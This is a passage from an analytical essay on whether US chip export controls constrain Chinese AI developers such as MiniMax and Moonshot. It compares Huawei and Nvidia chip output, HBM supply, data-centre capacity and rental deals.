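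Both parties in Congress want stricter controls. When Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". He named smuggling and remote access from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as problems (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security.

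Huang told Scott that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). If a Chinese developer trains a good model on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, that is evidence of gaps in the controls, and stricter enforcement might help, but stricter enforcement of the rules on Nvidia chips would make no difference if the developer uses Huawei's chips. MiniMax hasn't named the chips it used to pre-train M4, so M4 isn't evidence of which problem matters more.

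The best evidence M4 adds for this side is the founder's statement that limited computing power was the biggest constraint on the model. If that is true, the controls probably weakened or delayed M4, although MiniMax's budget and mistakes also held it back. Nobody can observe the model MiniMax would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia chips.

### Can China make enough chips?

A third view is that the controls' success depends on how many chips China can get, which can't be determined from a single model. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the two companies by multiplying the number of chips each produces by the performance of each chip. M4 can only change how much work a developer gets out of a chip, which affects neither number.

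Chinese companies already supply about half of the country's accelerators. Chi and Xu give total shipments for the first half of 2026 as about 2.008 million. IDC's shares for the five largest Chinese makers add up to 47%:

| Maker | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | 100,000 |
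| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | 60,000 |
| Others | 19% | 380,000 |

The last row includes both smaller Chinese makers and foreign companies such as AMD, so the domestic share must be between 47% and 66%. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put it above half in July.

Chip counts can be misleading because chips differ so much in speed. IDC doesn't specify which models make up Nvidia's 678,000 chips, or whether they include the B200 and B300, which the controls forbid. Nvidia's chips would provide about a quarter to a third as much computing power as Huawei's 572,000 if they were all H20s, and four to six times as much if they were all B300s. If half of China's new chips are domestic, they could therefore provide much more or much less than half of its new computing power.

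Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million much faster ones. In total arithmetic speed, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million.

HBM is the main limit on Huawei's production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of where Huawei gets the memory for this year's chips.

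| Chip | Source of memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are the least certain, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors, an estimate it calls highly speculative.

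The 950DT makes up about 320,000 of the total. Epoch AI assumes these will have 96 GB of memory each, but MiniMax's comparison with the GB300 fits the 144 GB version. If Huawei made only the 144 GB version, the same amount of memory would be enough for about 213,000 chips.

That is still enough for a lot of inference. At the speed MiniMax reports, 213,000 chips could generate text for about 3.4 million M4 users at once, with other chips processing their inputs, which is what Huawei designed the 950PR to do. But all of China's developers have to share these chips, and each person may run several agents at once.

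China is expanding its own HBM production quickly. Its largest memory maker, CXMT, used 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites estimates that this will rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even so, Huawei's 2028 output using only Chinese HBM would be equivalent to about one million H100s, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total output in 2026, including chips that use foreign memory or the slower kind, is about the same. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's supply will fall from 75% to 65% because T-Head and other Chinese designers need HBM too.

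Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the main limit in decode. By that measure, its output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Its prices may also be competitive. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar. For a developer like MiniMax, the main drawback of using 950DTs for inference may be the difficulty of getting enough of them.

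Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output that year would be equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s, still less than Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. Those forecasts depend on policy as well as engineering. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group considers two directions for US policy, making deals with China or strictly enforcing the controls, and expects something in between.

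### How large is the gap in computing power?

Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% as much computing power as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the United States.

Huawei doesn't publish the number of chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye estimated it from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building to estimate how much electricity its computers use. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were available when each building opened, allowing four months for installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

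The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has 3% to 12% of its capacity. Of the Chinese sites they examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Horinger is nevertheless big enough to train a model like M4. At the speed implied by Meituan's training run, its 910Cs could do M4's estimated pre-training in 10 to 20 days, depending on whether Meituan counted each 910C as one accelerator or two. This estimate assumes that Meituan used 910Cs. It also assumes that one developer could use the whole site, which is unlikely because Horinger probably serves many customers.

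The gap still allows a Chinese company to train one model of M4's size, but it limits how often the company can do so and how large the next model can be. At the same efficiency, the owner of Colossus 2 could do 14 such runs in the same time and keep the best result, or do a single run 14 times as large.

The comparison covers single sites, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two countries. China's chips are spread over many places, and Horinger had used only about 11% of the 910Cs sold. This dispersion is a serious problem for pre-training but matters much less for serving customers or producing rollouts, the two jobs MiniMax seems to have used Chinese chips for.

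Horinger is growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, when a building with 950DTs is due to open. That would be about 12% of what Colossus 2 has now.

### Does efficiency close the gap?

A technique that makes every chip three times as productive leaves the ratio between the two sides unchanged, so if Nvidia's output was worth 25 times Huawei's before, it still is. The smaller side gains more only if it needs a fixed amount of computing, such as enough to serve its existing customers, or if the technique reduces the need for something it lacks and its rival has.

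M4's design would help a GB300 as well as Chinese chips, so it doesn't clearly meet the second condition, even though it replaces scarce HBM with SSDs that Chinese factories can make. The table shows how many users each chip could serve if 64 chips held M4's weights in FP4, and every user had a conversation of one million tokens and received 100 tokens a second. The numbers are calculated from the chips' specifications.

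| | 950DT, 96 GB | 950DT, 144 GB | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data in HBM | 3.8 | 6.3 | 13.6 |
| Most data on SSDs | 8.4 | 8.4 | 26.5 |
| Gain | 2.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |

The chips run out of space when everything is in HBM, but with SSDs the limit becomes memory bandwidth, which the 144 GB version of Huawei's chip soon reaches. The GB300 has more bandwidth left after reading the weights, so it gains more from SSDs, and its lead over this version grows from about two times to about three. At 50 tokens a second, both chips would gain more than four times and the lead would hardly change.

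The 96 GB version gains the most. Huawei lists it with the same bandwidth as the larger version, so with SSDs it could serve just as many of these users. Huawei could then make 50% more chips from the same supply of HBM. This is probably the most important way M4's design could weaken the controls, because it would increase both the number of useful chips and the work each one does.

Nvidia could also save HBM. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is considering versions of its future Rubin Ultra chip with as little as 192 GB of HBM, because HBM is scarce and expensive for everyone. Still, the same saving is worth more to Huawei as long as memory limits its production.

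However, SSDs can't match the speed of HBM. The 950PR has 128 GB of the slower memory that China can make in quantity, and it can read only 16 GB in the 10 milliseconds available for a token. But in the example above, the weights alone take up 21 GB per chip. An operator could spread the weights out further, but that would require more chips and more communication between them.

The savings also do little for pre-training, where the controls are most restrictive. M4's attention mechanism takes longer to train than the one it replaced, according to the estimate given earlier. MiniMax has also published its storage software, so companies with Nvidia chips can build on it. The leading American developers mostly keep their own improvements secret, so they may gain more from sharing than they lose.

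### Why Moonshot still depends on Nvidia

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, relies heavily on Nvidia chips in other countries. It usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the matter said the gap between releases could grow to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

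If Moonshot released a model once a year instead of every six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, and almost a year old just before the next release. That would matter quite a lot if other developers kept improving at the same pace.

Moonshot AI was short of computing power even before the new rule on renting chips abroad. In July 2026 it stopped accepting new subscribers for Kimi K3 because it couldn't keep up with demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). That month it was also looking for more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, which it planned to make much larger than K3, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

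The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia when the US government announced the rule in November. The $150 million would rent about 2,400 B300 chips for a year at the late-November price of $7.19 an hour per chip. Running at a third of their peak FP8 speed, those chips could do M4's estimated pre-training in about five weeks.

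Moonshot would need about 12,000 950DTs to replace them for pre-training, even if Huawei's software were as good. That is 4–6% of the 950DTs that Huawei may make in 2026. One developer could perhaps get that many, but several others are losing overseas capacity at the same time and will want the same chips.

Moonshot has looked for other ways to get Nvidia chips. It reportedly asked European data centres about capacity, mainly for inference but also for training (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*). Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, which would take nearly 11 months to pre-train a model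 like M4.

Moonshot is one of China's best developers, and its behaviour suggests that it doesn't yet regard domestic chips as a full replacement for Nvidia's. But the forecast of a longer release cycle comes from unnamed people, and it assumes Moonshot loses all its overseas computing.

Factors other than the controls are also slowing Chinese developers. The Business Times reports that Z.AI (also called Zhipu) has missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. One reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder to distil their models. The new rule could delay GLM-5.5 further, to early 2027 or later. If Chinese releases slow down over the next year, it will be hard to tell how much is due to fewer chips and how much to less distillation.

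M4 can't show how well MiniMax would cope with the new rule, because its pre-training was largely complete before the rule took effect. MiniMax may have rented chips abroad for pre-training, as Moonshot did. MiniMax's next large pre-training run will be a better test, especially if the company reports which chips it used.
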